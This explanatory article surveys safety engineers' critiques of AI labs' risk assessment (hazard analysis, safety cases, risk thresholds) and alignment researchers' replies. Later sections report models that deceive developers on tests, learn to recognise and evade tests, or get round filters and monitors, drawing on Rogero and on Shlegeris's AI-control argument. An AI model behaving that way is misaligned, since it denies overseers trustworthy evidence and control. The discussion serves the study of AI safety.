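# How machine learning researchers received safety engineers' critiques of AI labs' risk practice

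## Safety engineering and the way AI labs assess risk

Safety engineering is the discipline of finding and reducing the ways a technical system, together with its operators and surroundings, can cause harm. Safety engineers work on aircraft, nuclear reactors, refineries and medical devices. In machine learning (ML), developers train a program on data instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. The resulting programs, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, are called learned systems. A handful of companies, usually called AI labs, train the most capable of these systems, known as frontier models, and have developed their own methods for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. Safety engineers have examined those methods and think many of them are poor. ML researchers have rejected some of the criticism, adopted some, and restated some in their own vocabulary.

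Safety engineering is several decades older than AI labs' practice of assessing risk. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) dates the discipline's beginnings to around the Second World War, when military operators noticed that accidents often came from avoidable design flaws and from human factors, meaning the way people and machines work together.

Safety engineers and AI researchers also mean different things by "safety", which causes trouble between them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, keep to the classical usage, in which safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security is about the harm the surroundings may do to the system. AI researchers use "safety" for a much wider range of harms. At a lab, stopping a user from tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent is "safety"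 work, but a classical engineer would class at least half of it as security.

### Hazard, risk and what remains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, for its basic terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, a tank of chlorine at a waterworks is a hazard, a leak from it is a hazardous event, and the risk depends on how likely a leak is and how many people live downwind.

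Suppose one kind of leak has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would injure ten people, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would injure a thousand. Both average a tenth of an injury a year, but many people would still call the second leak worse. The definition allows for that view, because a "combination" of probability and severity doesn't have to mean one multiplied by the other.

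An engineer first tries to eliminate a hazard, for example by disinfecting water with something less poisonous. If that is impossible, the engineer tries to make the harm less likely or less severe. The risk that remains after all safeguards is called the residual risk. It is almost never zero, so a person or organisation has to decide whether to accept it. Safety engineers call them the risk owner or duty holder, and expect them to record the decision and everything done beforehand.

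One way to decide how much residual risk is acceptable is to set a risk threshold, a level of risk above which nobody may build or use the system. Under civil aviation's well-known threshold, no catastrophic failure must be expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which engineers usually translate as less than one chance in a billion per flight hour. British safety regulation rests on a different principle, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires the owner to keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Because the disproportion must be gross, the owner still has to install a safeguard that costs somewhat more than it seems to be worth.

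Feakins and colleagues point out that if a system has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite, and so does the risk. They suggest that ALARP (keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable") eases the problem. It is hard to see how it could do so alone, because no expense is grossly disproportionate to preventing unlimited harm.

### Why safety belongs to the whole system

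Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it makes no sense to discuss the safety of a mechanism without saying where it will operate and who will operate it, because the hazards lie in the environment. An autopilot that holds an aeroplane at 3,000 metres, for example, is harmless over the sea but lethal in front of a mountain. The US Federal Aviation Administration works on this basis. It certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but not software on its own, which it assesses only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane.

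For the same reason, safety is different from reliability. A reliable component is one that meets its specification. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is a standard work in the field, illustrates the difference with a water tank. The specification requires the tank to hold water up to a certain pressure, and an engineer can make it more reliable by using thicker walls. The thicker tank ruptures less often, but when it does, the water inside is at a much higher pressure and the burst does more damage. Whether the change makes anyone safer depends not only on how much rarer the ruptures are, which is a matter of reliability, but also on how much worse they are and who is standing nearby.

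The gap can be even wider with software, because a program can meet its specification perfectly when the specification itself is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step in which engineers check that the finished system meets its safety requirements. They trace all the failures to an earlier step, in which engineers should have ensured that the requirements covered every hazard. (They presumably mean failures of the aircraft's own systems, not accidents caused by weather or crews.) Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. In two fatal crashes, the sensor was wrong. The designers had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of a fault in that single sensor.

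### Looking for hazards in advance

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the conditions under which a system could cause harm, made before the harm occurs. In the sequence that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers first describe the environment and what the system is supposed to do in it. They then carry out the hazard analysis, use it to write safety requirements, and check that these deal with every hazard they found. Only then do they specify how the system will work, build it and verify it. In practice, engineers have to repeat steps because safeguards bring hazards of their own. For example, if they add a fire suppression system to protect an aircraft's electronics bay, they must then analyze what happens when the suppression system fails.

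Two techniques come up repeatedly in the argument over AI. In the first, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the analyst divides a system or process into parts or steps and asks how each could go wrong. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and on American nuclear power plants. Rismani and colleagues list seven steps for carrying out an FMEA, shown below alongside an invented example, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines on a pharmacy's website.

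| Step | Pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|
| 1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of the process | Tell customers the correct dose of a medicine |
| 2. Identify how each function can fail (the failure mode) | The chatbot gives the adult dose for a child |
| 3. Identify the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10 | The child takes an overdose and needs hospital treatment: 8 |
| 4. Identify the cause and score how often it occurs from 1 to 10 | The model loses track of the child's age in a long conversation: 3 |
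| 5. Identify the controls that could catch the failure and score the difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 | A pharmacist reads a small sample of conversations the next day: 7 |
| 6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number | 8 × 3 × 7 = 168 |
| 7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers | Compare every dose with a children's dosing table before the customer sees it |

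The scale in the fifth step is easy to reverse by mistake. By convention, 10 means the failure is hardest to detect, so a high score in any column makes the total worse. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in the opposite direction, from least to most likely to be detected. Multiplying those scores would move easily noticed failures up the list and hidden ones down.

The score of 168, out of a possible 1,000, helps the team decide what to fix first. It is meaningful only relative to other scores in the same analysis, and is not a probability or a forecast of injuries. If the automatic comparison with the dosing table cuts the difficulty of detection from 7 to 2, the score falls to 48 and another failure moves up the list. But a minor problem can score higher than a deadly one. A failure that kills (severity 10), seldom happens (2) and is fairly easy to catch (3) scores 60, while a minor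 annoyance (3) that happens often (6) and is moderately hard to spot (5) scores 90. A careful team therefore also reads the severity column separately.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, starts from the whole system and does not consider likelihood. The analyst treats the system as a set of controllers, which can be software, people or organisations. Each controller acts on something and receives feedback from it. NASA and the nuclear and aviation industries have used the method. Rismani and colleagues divide it into four steps.

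The analyst begins by asking who has a stake in the system and what losses they want to avoid. For the pharmacy, the loss is an injured customer, and the hazard is that a parent acts on a dose unsuited to the child. The analyst then draws the control structure. The pharmacy's managers write the chatbot's instructions and can switch it off. The chatbot advises customers or refers them to a pharmacist. Questions and complaints travel in the opposite direction. The company that trained the underlying model also belongs on the diagram, because it can change the chatbot's behaviour with an update.

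Next, the analyst identifies when it would be unsafe to omit each control action, perform it incorrectly, or perform it at the wrong time. For example, if a parent describes the symptoms of an overdose, it is unsafe for the chatbot not to refer them to a pharmacist, or to do so only after several paragraphs of home remedies. It is also unsafe for the managers to wait two weeks after the first complaint to switch off the chatbot.

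The last step is to work out how each of these unsafe control actions could happen. For example, complaints about the chatbot might go to a general customer service inbox that the managers in charge of the chatbot never read. No part of the software has broken, so an FMEA confined to the chatbot would have no row for this problem, but an STPA analyst would probably notice it while drawing the feedback arrows. However, STPA doesn't produce scores for ranking the problems identified. Rismani and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

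### The safety case

Assurance is the work of building and checking justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is a separate job from finding and reducing hazards, because it involves convincing someone else that the result is good enough. Its best-known product is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

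The safety case began in Britain, where the nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. Regulations made in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, required operators of offshore oil and gas installations to produce safety cases, and the practice has since spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings. It suits regulators who set a goal and leave the operator to argue that it has met the goal, rather than those who prescribe technical details such as pipe thickness.

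A safety case begins with a main claim, for example that a pharmacy's chatbot is acceptably safe for answering questions about non-prescription medicines on its website. Narrower claims support it, often one for each hazard, such as the claim that no child's dose reaches a customer without passing an automatic check. Evidence, such as test results, supports these claims in turn. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. A good assessor challenges this reasoning, asking, for example, whether the tests include long conversations and whether the check works when a customer gives the child's weight instead of the age. Engineers often draw the structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this form.

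Assurance engineers expect a team to start the safety case when development starts and to revise it until the system goes out of service. They use the term "paper safety" for writing the case at the end to justify a decision already made. AI safety researchers have adapted the safety case for frontier models, usually to argue about catastrophic risk, and the adapted version is called an alignment safety case.

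### How AI labs assess risk

AI labs instead got used to training a model and then testing what it could do. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack a model and its safeguards to find ways round them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries and an automated system that the company had completed by October 2026. Labs publish the results in system cards, which describe a particular model's risks and the steps taken against them. A lab decides how to act on the results under its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation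 METR, counts twelve, nine of them with explicit capability thresholds. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards. Some frameworks now do more than match safeguards to capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and requires Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. The frameworks are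 also no longer purely voluntary, because a Californian law, SB 53, obliges large frontier developers to publish one.

Some of the labs' terms have near equivalents in safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues match the labs' "threat model", a path by which a model could lead to serious harm, with the hazardous event. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold concerns how probable and severe the harm is. Risk also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards surround it and what defences exist in the outside world, so two labs could release equally capable models and run very different risks.

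### Who counts as what

Here, a safety engineer is someone whose training or career is in assuring systems whose failure can kill people or destroy property. Bloomfield and Rushby are clear examples. They call themselves outsiders who use AI but neither research nor develop it, although they first wrote about AI assurance more than 35 years ago. An ML researcher is someone who builds, trains or studies machine learning systems. This includes people who work on AI safety in labs, non-profit organisations and government institutes, most of whom came to the subject through ML rather than through work on aircraft or reactors. Feakins and colleagues make much the same distinction between an assurance community and an alignment community.

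A person's employer doesn't reliably show whether they are a safety engineer or a machine learning researcher, and some people are both. Four of the seven authors who brought FMEA and STPA to ML practitioners in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* listed Google as an affiliation.

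## What the safety engineers charged

Safety engineers have made their case against AI labs mainly in position papers, policy briefs and book chapters. These are good evidence of what the engineers objected to and why, but they do not show whether anyone at a lab read the criticism or acted on it, and none of these authors tried to find out. The engineers also worked mostly from published documents, so when they write that a lab does no hazard analysis, they have shown only that it has not published one.

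### Judging the model instead of the system

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. He argued that researchers in "AI safety" had concentrated on the inside of the model, such as its input data and its reward function (the score that training pushes a model to increase), and had paid much less attention to who would use the model and what they would do with its output.

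One of Dobbe's examples is predictive policing. A program forecasts criminal activity, and a researcher adjusts it until the forecasts meet some mathematical standard of fairness. But police officers still decide where to patrol and whom to arrest. If they already patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests will go into the training data for the next version of the program. Testing the model before delivery would not reveal this feedback loop, because it depends partly on the officers' decisions.

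Another case is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the highway. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky. US accident investigators agreed that the software could not identify the lorry, but they also faulted a design that let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A better vision model would have helped, but so would preventing Autopilot from running on roads with crossing traffic. An engineer studying only the vision model would be unlikely to suggest the second fix.

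Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, made the same charge against the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts. The report's glossary defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and defines a system as one or more models together with components such as user interfaces and content filters, but not people. Dobbe objected that anyone who defines a system this way will overlook remedies outside it, such as training for operators, rules for how staff use the output, or a ban on some uses.

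The review also concluded that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Dobbe considers this a finding about reliability, not safety. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still be dangerous if its owner uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but pilots train for sudden changes and can check the forecast against live measurements, so flights stay safe.

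Dobbe ends by calling "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron, because a general-purpose model has no particular setting from which engineers could derive safety requirements. In many safety-critical settings, Dobbe would rather engineers built something simpler.

A glossary is weak evidence about a long review, and the review is not a lab's policy. Dobbe also acknowledges that the review discusses system safety approaches, although not in its executive summary. The argument fits some harms less well than others, since a working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any setting.

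### Three steps out of eight

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* for a conference on AI labs' safety frameworks that the UK AI Safety Institute held in Berkeley in November 2024. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and ask how many of them AI developers carry out.

"Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 research proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, did best. Under the proposal, developers would write a mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier would then check the AI system's behaviour against both. Bloomfield and Rushby counted three steps that this covers.

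| Step | What it means for an autopilot | In Guaranteed Safe AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the aeroplane, the weather, the crew and the ways sensors fail | Yes |
| 2. System requirements | State that the autopilot must hold altitude within a set range | No |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Look for circumstances that could cause harm, such as an uncommanded dive | No |
| 4. Safety requirements | Rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe | Yes |
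| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard | No |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the autopilot will work | No |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Build it and show that it meets the safety requirements | Yes |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue that all this work justifies letting it fly | No |

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the other steps may be implicit in the proposal, but they want developers to carry them out explicitly because they consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the hardest and most likely to go wrong. The aviation record explains their worry. If accidents come from overlooked hazards rather than failures of verification, a perfect verifier improves only the part of the process that already works.

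The safety engineers judged the labs' frameworks more harshly. None of the company or national frameworks they examined discussed explicit safety requirements, or an architecture in which one component makes up for the weakness of another. They found instead red-teaming, which they consider weak evidence, and fine-tuning (extra training to adjust a model's behaviour). They compared using fine-tuning as a safeguard to a fox guarding the henhouse, since the developer is relying on a poorly understood model to restrain itself.

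They recommend instead a guard, a separate component that checks the main one while it runs, such as the dosing table that checks the pharmacy chatbot's answers. Engineers can assure the table thoroughly without understanding the chatbot, because the table is short, ordinary software. Similarly, a nuclear reactor's protection system monitors a few measurements, such as temperature and flow, without modelling everything in the core. A guard is most useful where checking an answer is easier than producing it, which isn't the case for much of what people ask of chatbots. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept that for a general assistant it is hard even to specify what a correct answer would be.

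Part of their complaint about red-teaming is that testing alone would take too long to show that a system is safe enough. To be 95% confident that a system meets civil aviation's one-in-a-billion threshold, an engineer would need to see about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years for a single machine. Aircraft engineers therefore rely mostly on knowing how the system works. A chatbot used by a hundred million people for ten minutes a day would reach three billion hours in about six months. But the public would be doing the testing, many failures would go unnoticed, and the company might well replace the model before then.

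Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of the stronger kind of argument they would like to see. Some people fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. An engineer could calculate that this is very improbable, but it is much more convincing to point out that the core does not contain enough fissile material. It is difficult to make such an argument about a large language model when nobody understands in detail how it works.

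Others have noticed the same gap at step 3. Mylius (2025) wrote in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that frontier companies do not describe in detail any structured approach to identifying hazards. Feakins and colleagues add that it is unclear which hazardous events these companies should look for.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build into their own products, usually does not know where it will be used or what safeguards will surround it. Steps 1 to 5 therefore fall largely to those companies. They also concede that steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any learned system, because engineers lack detailed knowledge of how it works. They suggest taking some representative uses and putting each through all eight steps.

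This concession makes the count of missing steps less damning, because a lab may have left out work that it could not do alone. That excuse does not cover the finished chatbots that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the public, since for those products the lab knows the interface, the safeguards and a great deal about the users. The claim that none of the frameworks mentioned these topics is harder to assess, because Bloomfield and Rushby do not list the frameworks they read.

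### Missing thresholds and captured words

A lab that completed every step would still need to know how safe its system had to be. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that society has not yet decided this for AI and that the labs have taken the decision for themselves. Heidy Khlaaf, who previously worked on hazard analysis at OpenAI, and Sarah Myers West are both at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry. They are mainly concerned with military uses of AI.

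The safety engineers take as their model the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. Starr held that engineers should estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and that society should then decide, through its representatives and regulators, how much of that risk to tolerate. He considered letting technical experts do both a mark of an autocratic society.

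For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, about the level of risk that people accept in everyday life, and a much stricter design target of 1 in 100 million. (Khlaaf and Myers West quote the target as equal to 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 1 in 100 million works out at 0.01.)

Engineers can turn such limits into requirements for particular pieces of equipment, which an assessor can then check. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the tank is allowed to burst at most once in 50,000 years. The relief valve can then fail in at most one emergency out of 5,000. This puts the valve at level 3 of the Safety Integrity Levels, a standard scale from 1 to 4. Level 3 covers equipment that fails between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times it is needed.

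Khlaaf and Myers West found nothing comparable in the labs' frameworks. They point out that labs commit to showing, for example, that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but give neither a probability nor a definition of catastrophe. They also reject average human performance as a standard for AI in safety-critical work, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

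According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most of the labs' frameworks measure a new model's danger against existing models, which can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that reserves its critical threshold for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack or other threat scenario. If each new model helped attackers 10% more than the last, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases attackers would be getting 2.6 times as much help.

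Safety engineers complained that AI researchers kept the terms of safety engineering but changed their meanings. Khlaaf and Myers West quote a Google DeepMind framework that describes a target "set based on a safety case", which could let a developer choose the target after seeing the evidence. An engineer would instead take the target from a risk threshold, then write a safety case to argue that the system meets it.

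The term "red-teaming" has also changed meaning. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds. Khlaaf and Myers West think the labs' version is closer to stress testing, in which engineers feed a system extreme inputs. But they think the labs' testers judge harm without a particular use of the system in mind.

Khlaaf and Myers West have the same objection to the word "safety" itself. AI researchers often use it to mean alignment, where a model pursues the goals people intend, or limits on a model's dangerous capabilities. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that safety depends on context and that no standard method exists for assessing it in general. They cite Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), among other works, in support.

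The dispute has practical consequences if officials misread the terms. An officer responsible for a weapons system might see the term "safety case" and assume that the document meets military standards. The new meaning of "safety" can also discredit the old one. In a February 2025 speech, US Vice-President JD Vance contrasted "hand-wringing about safety" with building things such as reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that safety engineering helps make power plants reliable.

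Their evidence that the meanings changed is good, because they quote the documents, but their evidence about motive is much weaker. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations are using talk of an arms race with China to speed up military adoption, but they also allow that the weakening of safety principles may be inadvertent. A researcher who picked up "safety case" from a colleague and used it loosely would write the same words. It is also hard to show that a lab has lowered its safety threshold when it has not stated one, which is a different fault and may be a worse one.

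### No figure for the risk that remains

A lab could meet part of this criticism by publishing its own estimate of the risk it is taking. Joe Rogero, who used to work in reliability engineering and risk assessment at ExxonMobil, knew of no major lab that had done so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants the world to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, published Rogero's essay, *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, in December 2025. Rogero now writes and edits for MIRI's communications team, according to its *Joe Rogero* page, though the essay carries a note that it does not speak for the whole institute.

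In mature industries, Rogero explains, engineers give decision-makers an estimate of the risk if nobody acts, a list of proposed actions, and an estimate of the residual risk afterwards. Decision-makers can then compare the risk with and without those actions. The developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* promises to "assess residual risk", but it sets its thresholds in words. Rogero admits that most companies keep their internal risk estimates private, but argues that AI labs should be an exception because they are gambling with everyone's life while insisting that their plans make the risk acceptable.

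To suggest how large that risk might be, Rogero compares it with risks that people have accepted elsewhere.

| Figure | Outcome | What the figure covers | Limit or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | One death | One source of danger at a refinery, for one year | Roughly the most that well-run companies routinely accept |
| 1 in 270 | Loss of the crew | One NASA mission | NASA's limit |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | Everyone dies | Igniting the atmosphere with a nuclear bomb | Limit above which the physicist Arthur Compton would have left the Manhattan Project |
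| 5 to 10% | Human extinction | The whole field of AI, in total | Median answers in a 2023 survey of AI experts |

The figures cannot be compared directly because they cover different periods. The refinery's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.4% over a 40-year career. NASA's limit applies to each launch, so an agency that flew two crews a year at that limit would have about a 0.7% chance of losing one each year. The survey's 5% is a total. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.5% a year if the danger lasts ten years, and about 0.05% a year if it lasts a hundred. The unconverted 5% is 500 times the refinery's limit, but the yearly risk is about 50 times the limit over ten years and 5 times over a hundred, and each lab would be responsible for only a share of that risk.

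Rogero warns readers about this problem and adds that the comparison ignores the benefits of AI. But the labs still compare badly after the probabilities are converted, because the outcomes are so different. With eight billion people alive, a 0.05% yearly chance of extinction means an average of four million deaths a year, whereas the refinery hazard causes an average of one death in 10,000 years. The astronauts also know the danger and choose to fly.

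The weak point of Rogero's comparison is the survey figure in the last row of the table. It is an opinion about what will happen, while the other three figures are limits on what someone would accept. Refinery engineers can draw on decades of accident data, but there is no such record for superintelligence, and Rogero says that traditional methods of risk assessment mostly fail there. A sceptic could therefore accept all three limits and dismiss the survey. The comparison gives labs a strong reason to produce their own estimate, but it is a poor substitute for one.

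Rogero doubts that anyone could reach Compton's standard. Rogero very roughly guesses that an international ban on superintelligence might cut the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that a huge investment in alignment research might cut it by another factor of ten. If the risk starts at 5%, both measures together would at best reduce it to 50 in a million, about 17 times what Compton would accept.

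The essay also applies a distinction from equipment maintenance to the way developers use their tests. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver notices it at once, whereas a flat spare is a hidden failure because the driver discovers it only in an emergency. Some tests give a model a chance to deceive its developers, and if it does, they have found an evident failure. If they then train the model until it passes the test, it could become honest, or it could become better at recognising tests and concealing what it does. Rogero finds the prospect of turning evident failures into hidden ones terrifying and says, without naming a lab, that the field sometimes uses such training.

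### Whether extinction is a credible hazard

When refinery engineers ask what the worst outcome could be, they consider only credible scenarios, such as a reactor explosion but not a meteor strike. Rogero counts human extinction through AI as credible, and the whole comparison of risks depends on that choice.

Most of the other critics focus on harms other than existential risk. Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risks speculative and regard them as a pretext for discarding established safety thresholds. Dobbe is more concerned with the climate, inequality and threats to democracy. Bloomfield and Rushby objected in 2024 that international commitments on AI concentrated too narrowly on malicious users of hypothetical future systems. They wanted equal attention for what they call "Artificial Fairly Good Intelligence", systems just good enough to put people out of work or fill the world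 with mediocre information. Such systems can do damage without being misused, and a small harm can become intolerable when millions of copies repeat it.

By October 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby had hardened their position, calling the attention given to existential risk "a distraction amounting to regulatory capture". They argued that superintelligence would require real intelligence, which they thought current technology was far from delivering, and that humanity owes its power less to intelligence than to cooperation, society and culture. AI has advanced quickly since they wrote, so the first argument is weaker than it was. They also argued, as Rogero might have, that even an improbable existential threat would call for massive assurance, whereas regulators mostly discuss trivial tests and protections inside the model.

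Safety engineering has no procedure that would settle the disagreement. Nuclear engineers design a plant to withstand certain worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, whose size they can estimate from past tsunamis. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is difficult to judge which events are credible, and that for AI it may be hard even to list enough of them. A lab would therefore get contradictory advice from its critics. Rogero would tell it that it is worrying about the right catastrophe and should stop work immediately, while Khlaaf and Myers West would tell it to worry about the people its products could harm now.

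The critics also disagree about quantifying risk. Rogero wants labs to do this, as do Khlaaf and Myers West. Dobbe follows Leveson in doubting that probability is always the best way to understand risk, because a single low probability can combine many dangerous situations and leave out what they are and how to prevent them. Dobbe would rather specify the states a system must never enter and add safeguards for the model's inevitable failures.

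They also disagree about whether alignment research is worth pursuing. Rogero expects it to help somewhat. Bloomfield and Rushby consider aligning opaque models intractable and urge developers to work on using AI safely instead. Dobbe criticizes AI researchers for neglecting system safety, but warned in 2022 that it would be naive to expect its methods to transfer easily, because AI systems are so flexible and can fail in so many ways.

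## The reply that safety engineering does not fit learned systems

Dobbe warned that methods from system safety would not transfer easily to AI. Some alignment researchers go further and doubt that they should look to safety engineering for much help. They have given their reasons mostly on web forums, in a book review, a brief post and an essay. One argument is that engineers cannot name or control the levels inside a neural network. Another is that a capable model might work against the people overseeing it. The most recent is that nobody can write down in advance what a very general AI should do.

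### A network without levels to control

In August 2020 Rohin Shah, who then wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research, reviewed Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had recommended the book, and Shah enjoyed it. Much of the review explains STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's theory of how accidents happen and the basis for STPA.

Leveson designed the theory for systems such as airlines, where people and machines affect one another too much for an analyst to study them separately and are too organised to average. An analyst can study each part of a simple machine separately and add up the results. A gas has too many molecules for that, but they move so randomly that averages describe it well. For a system like an airline, Leveson instead uses levels, with a controller at each level that enforces safety constraints on the level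 below. Each controller needs a goal, a set of actions, a way to sense what is happening, and a model of the process it controls.

Many accidents happen because that model is wrong. In 1995 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 965, descending towards Cali in Colombia, had clearance to fly to a waypoint called Rozo, which their paper charts marked with an R. One of them entered R in the flight computer and picked the first waypoint on the list it offered, which did not include Rozo. The aeroplane turned and hit a mountain. The accident report blamed the pilots. Leveson also blamed the design, because the computer and the charts used different names. Later litigation put 17% of the liability on the software's manufacturer.

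Shah thought these ideas were useful for managing AI's effects on society. For example, AI might produce dangerous technologies before people are ready for them, so a government could impose a constraint that AI systems report potentially important inventions to a committee. Shah said that people in AI governance were already doing this sort of work but describing it in different words.

Shah saw less use for Leveson's method in alignment. The method needs a system with levels that an analyst can describe and act on. An alignment researcher usually studies a single neural network, which is fairly unitary, though it has some structure. In a network that recognises images, for example, the early layers detect edges and the later ones detect dogs' faces. But in 2020 researchers had no good language for the levels inside an advanced AI system and no way to control the ones in the middle. They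 could choose the incentives that training applies to the whole network, or speculate about what was inside.

This is a fair description of the inside of a network, but most of Leveson's method concerns what surrounds it. In the pharmacy example, the chatbot is a single box on the STPA analyst's diagram. Mylius has taken a similar approach in applying STPA to frontier AI. No one needed to study the Cali pilots' brains to see what was wrong with the charts. Engineers have never been able to specify the inner workings of the people in a system, so they change the training, displays and procedures around them. The comparison is limited, though, because engineers have watched a great many pilots, who tend to make similar mistakes and nearly all want to land safely.

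Shah's point also leads to a different conclusion in Leveson's own terms. A lab overseeing a network has a goal, some actions (it can retrain the network, restrict it or switch it off) and some means of sensing what the network does, but it lacks a good model of the process it controls. An engineer who follows Leveson would conclude that the lab is an unreliable controller and needs other controllers around it, not that the theory fails to apply.

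Few readers argued with the review. A software reliability engineer welcomed it and wanted more people to study how real systems fail. Another reader thought most of the book did not apply and doubted that constraints could contain an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. But that reader thought the chapter on STPA might help people design safety interlocks and that the chapter on safety culture was broadly applicable. Neither reader answered the point about unitary networks.

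Shah treated the two disciplines as compatible. In the review, Shah explained that an AI which tries to do what its operator wants would be a useful building block for enforcing whatever safety constraints society eventually chooses. By 2025 Shah was at Google DeepMind and first author of the company's long paper on technical AGI safety. It proposes training methods to align a model, along with monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if the model is still misaligned. Monitoring and access controls act from outside the model and treat it as a single unit.

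### An adversary inside opaque parts

Buck Shlegeris, in *Buck's Shortform* (begun 2019), made a different objection in 2024. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, meaning ways to use models safely even if they are trying to get round the safeguards. The post was about the safety case, but its argument applies to safety engineering in general:

1. Aeroplanes and reactors are hard to make safe because they are extremely complicated. Engineers can understand and test the parts, and their main job is to manage the complexity of the whole.
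2. The dangers that AI labs want to address with safety cases are adversarial. The adversary may be a person misusing the model, or the model itself.
3. An AI system is fairly simple in its layout, perhaps one model with access to some tools, but the model is hard to understand.
4. AI researchers therefore face a different kind of problem and should not take safety engineering as their main source of ideas.

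Shlegeris also dismissed information security as a model. Its practitioners face adversaries, but they too spend most of their effort on complexity. Some researchers had tried to adapt safety cases to security, but Shlegeris considered that work experimental.

The reply depends mostly on its second premise. A relief valve works the same whether or not an inspector is watching. If it sticks once in 10,000 emergencies, an engineer who runs 30,000 tests has a 95% chance of seeing it stick at least once. A model that can recognise tests might pass all 30,000 and then misbehave the first time nobody is checking.

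An adversary also undermines the common practice of multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. Suppose a filter and a separate monitor each miss 1 dangerous answer in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same answer 1 time in 10,000. But an attacker who finds one trick that fools both gets through every time.

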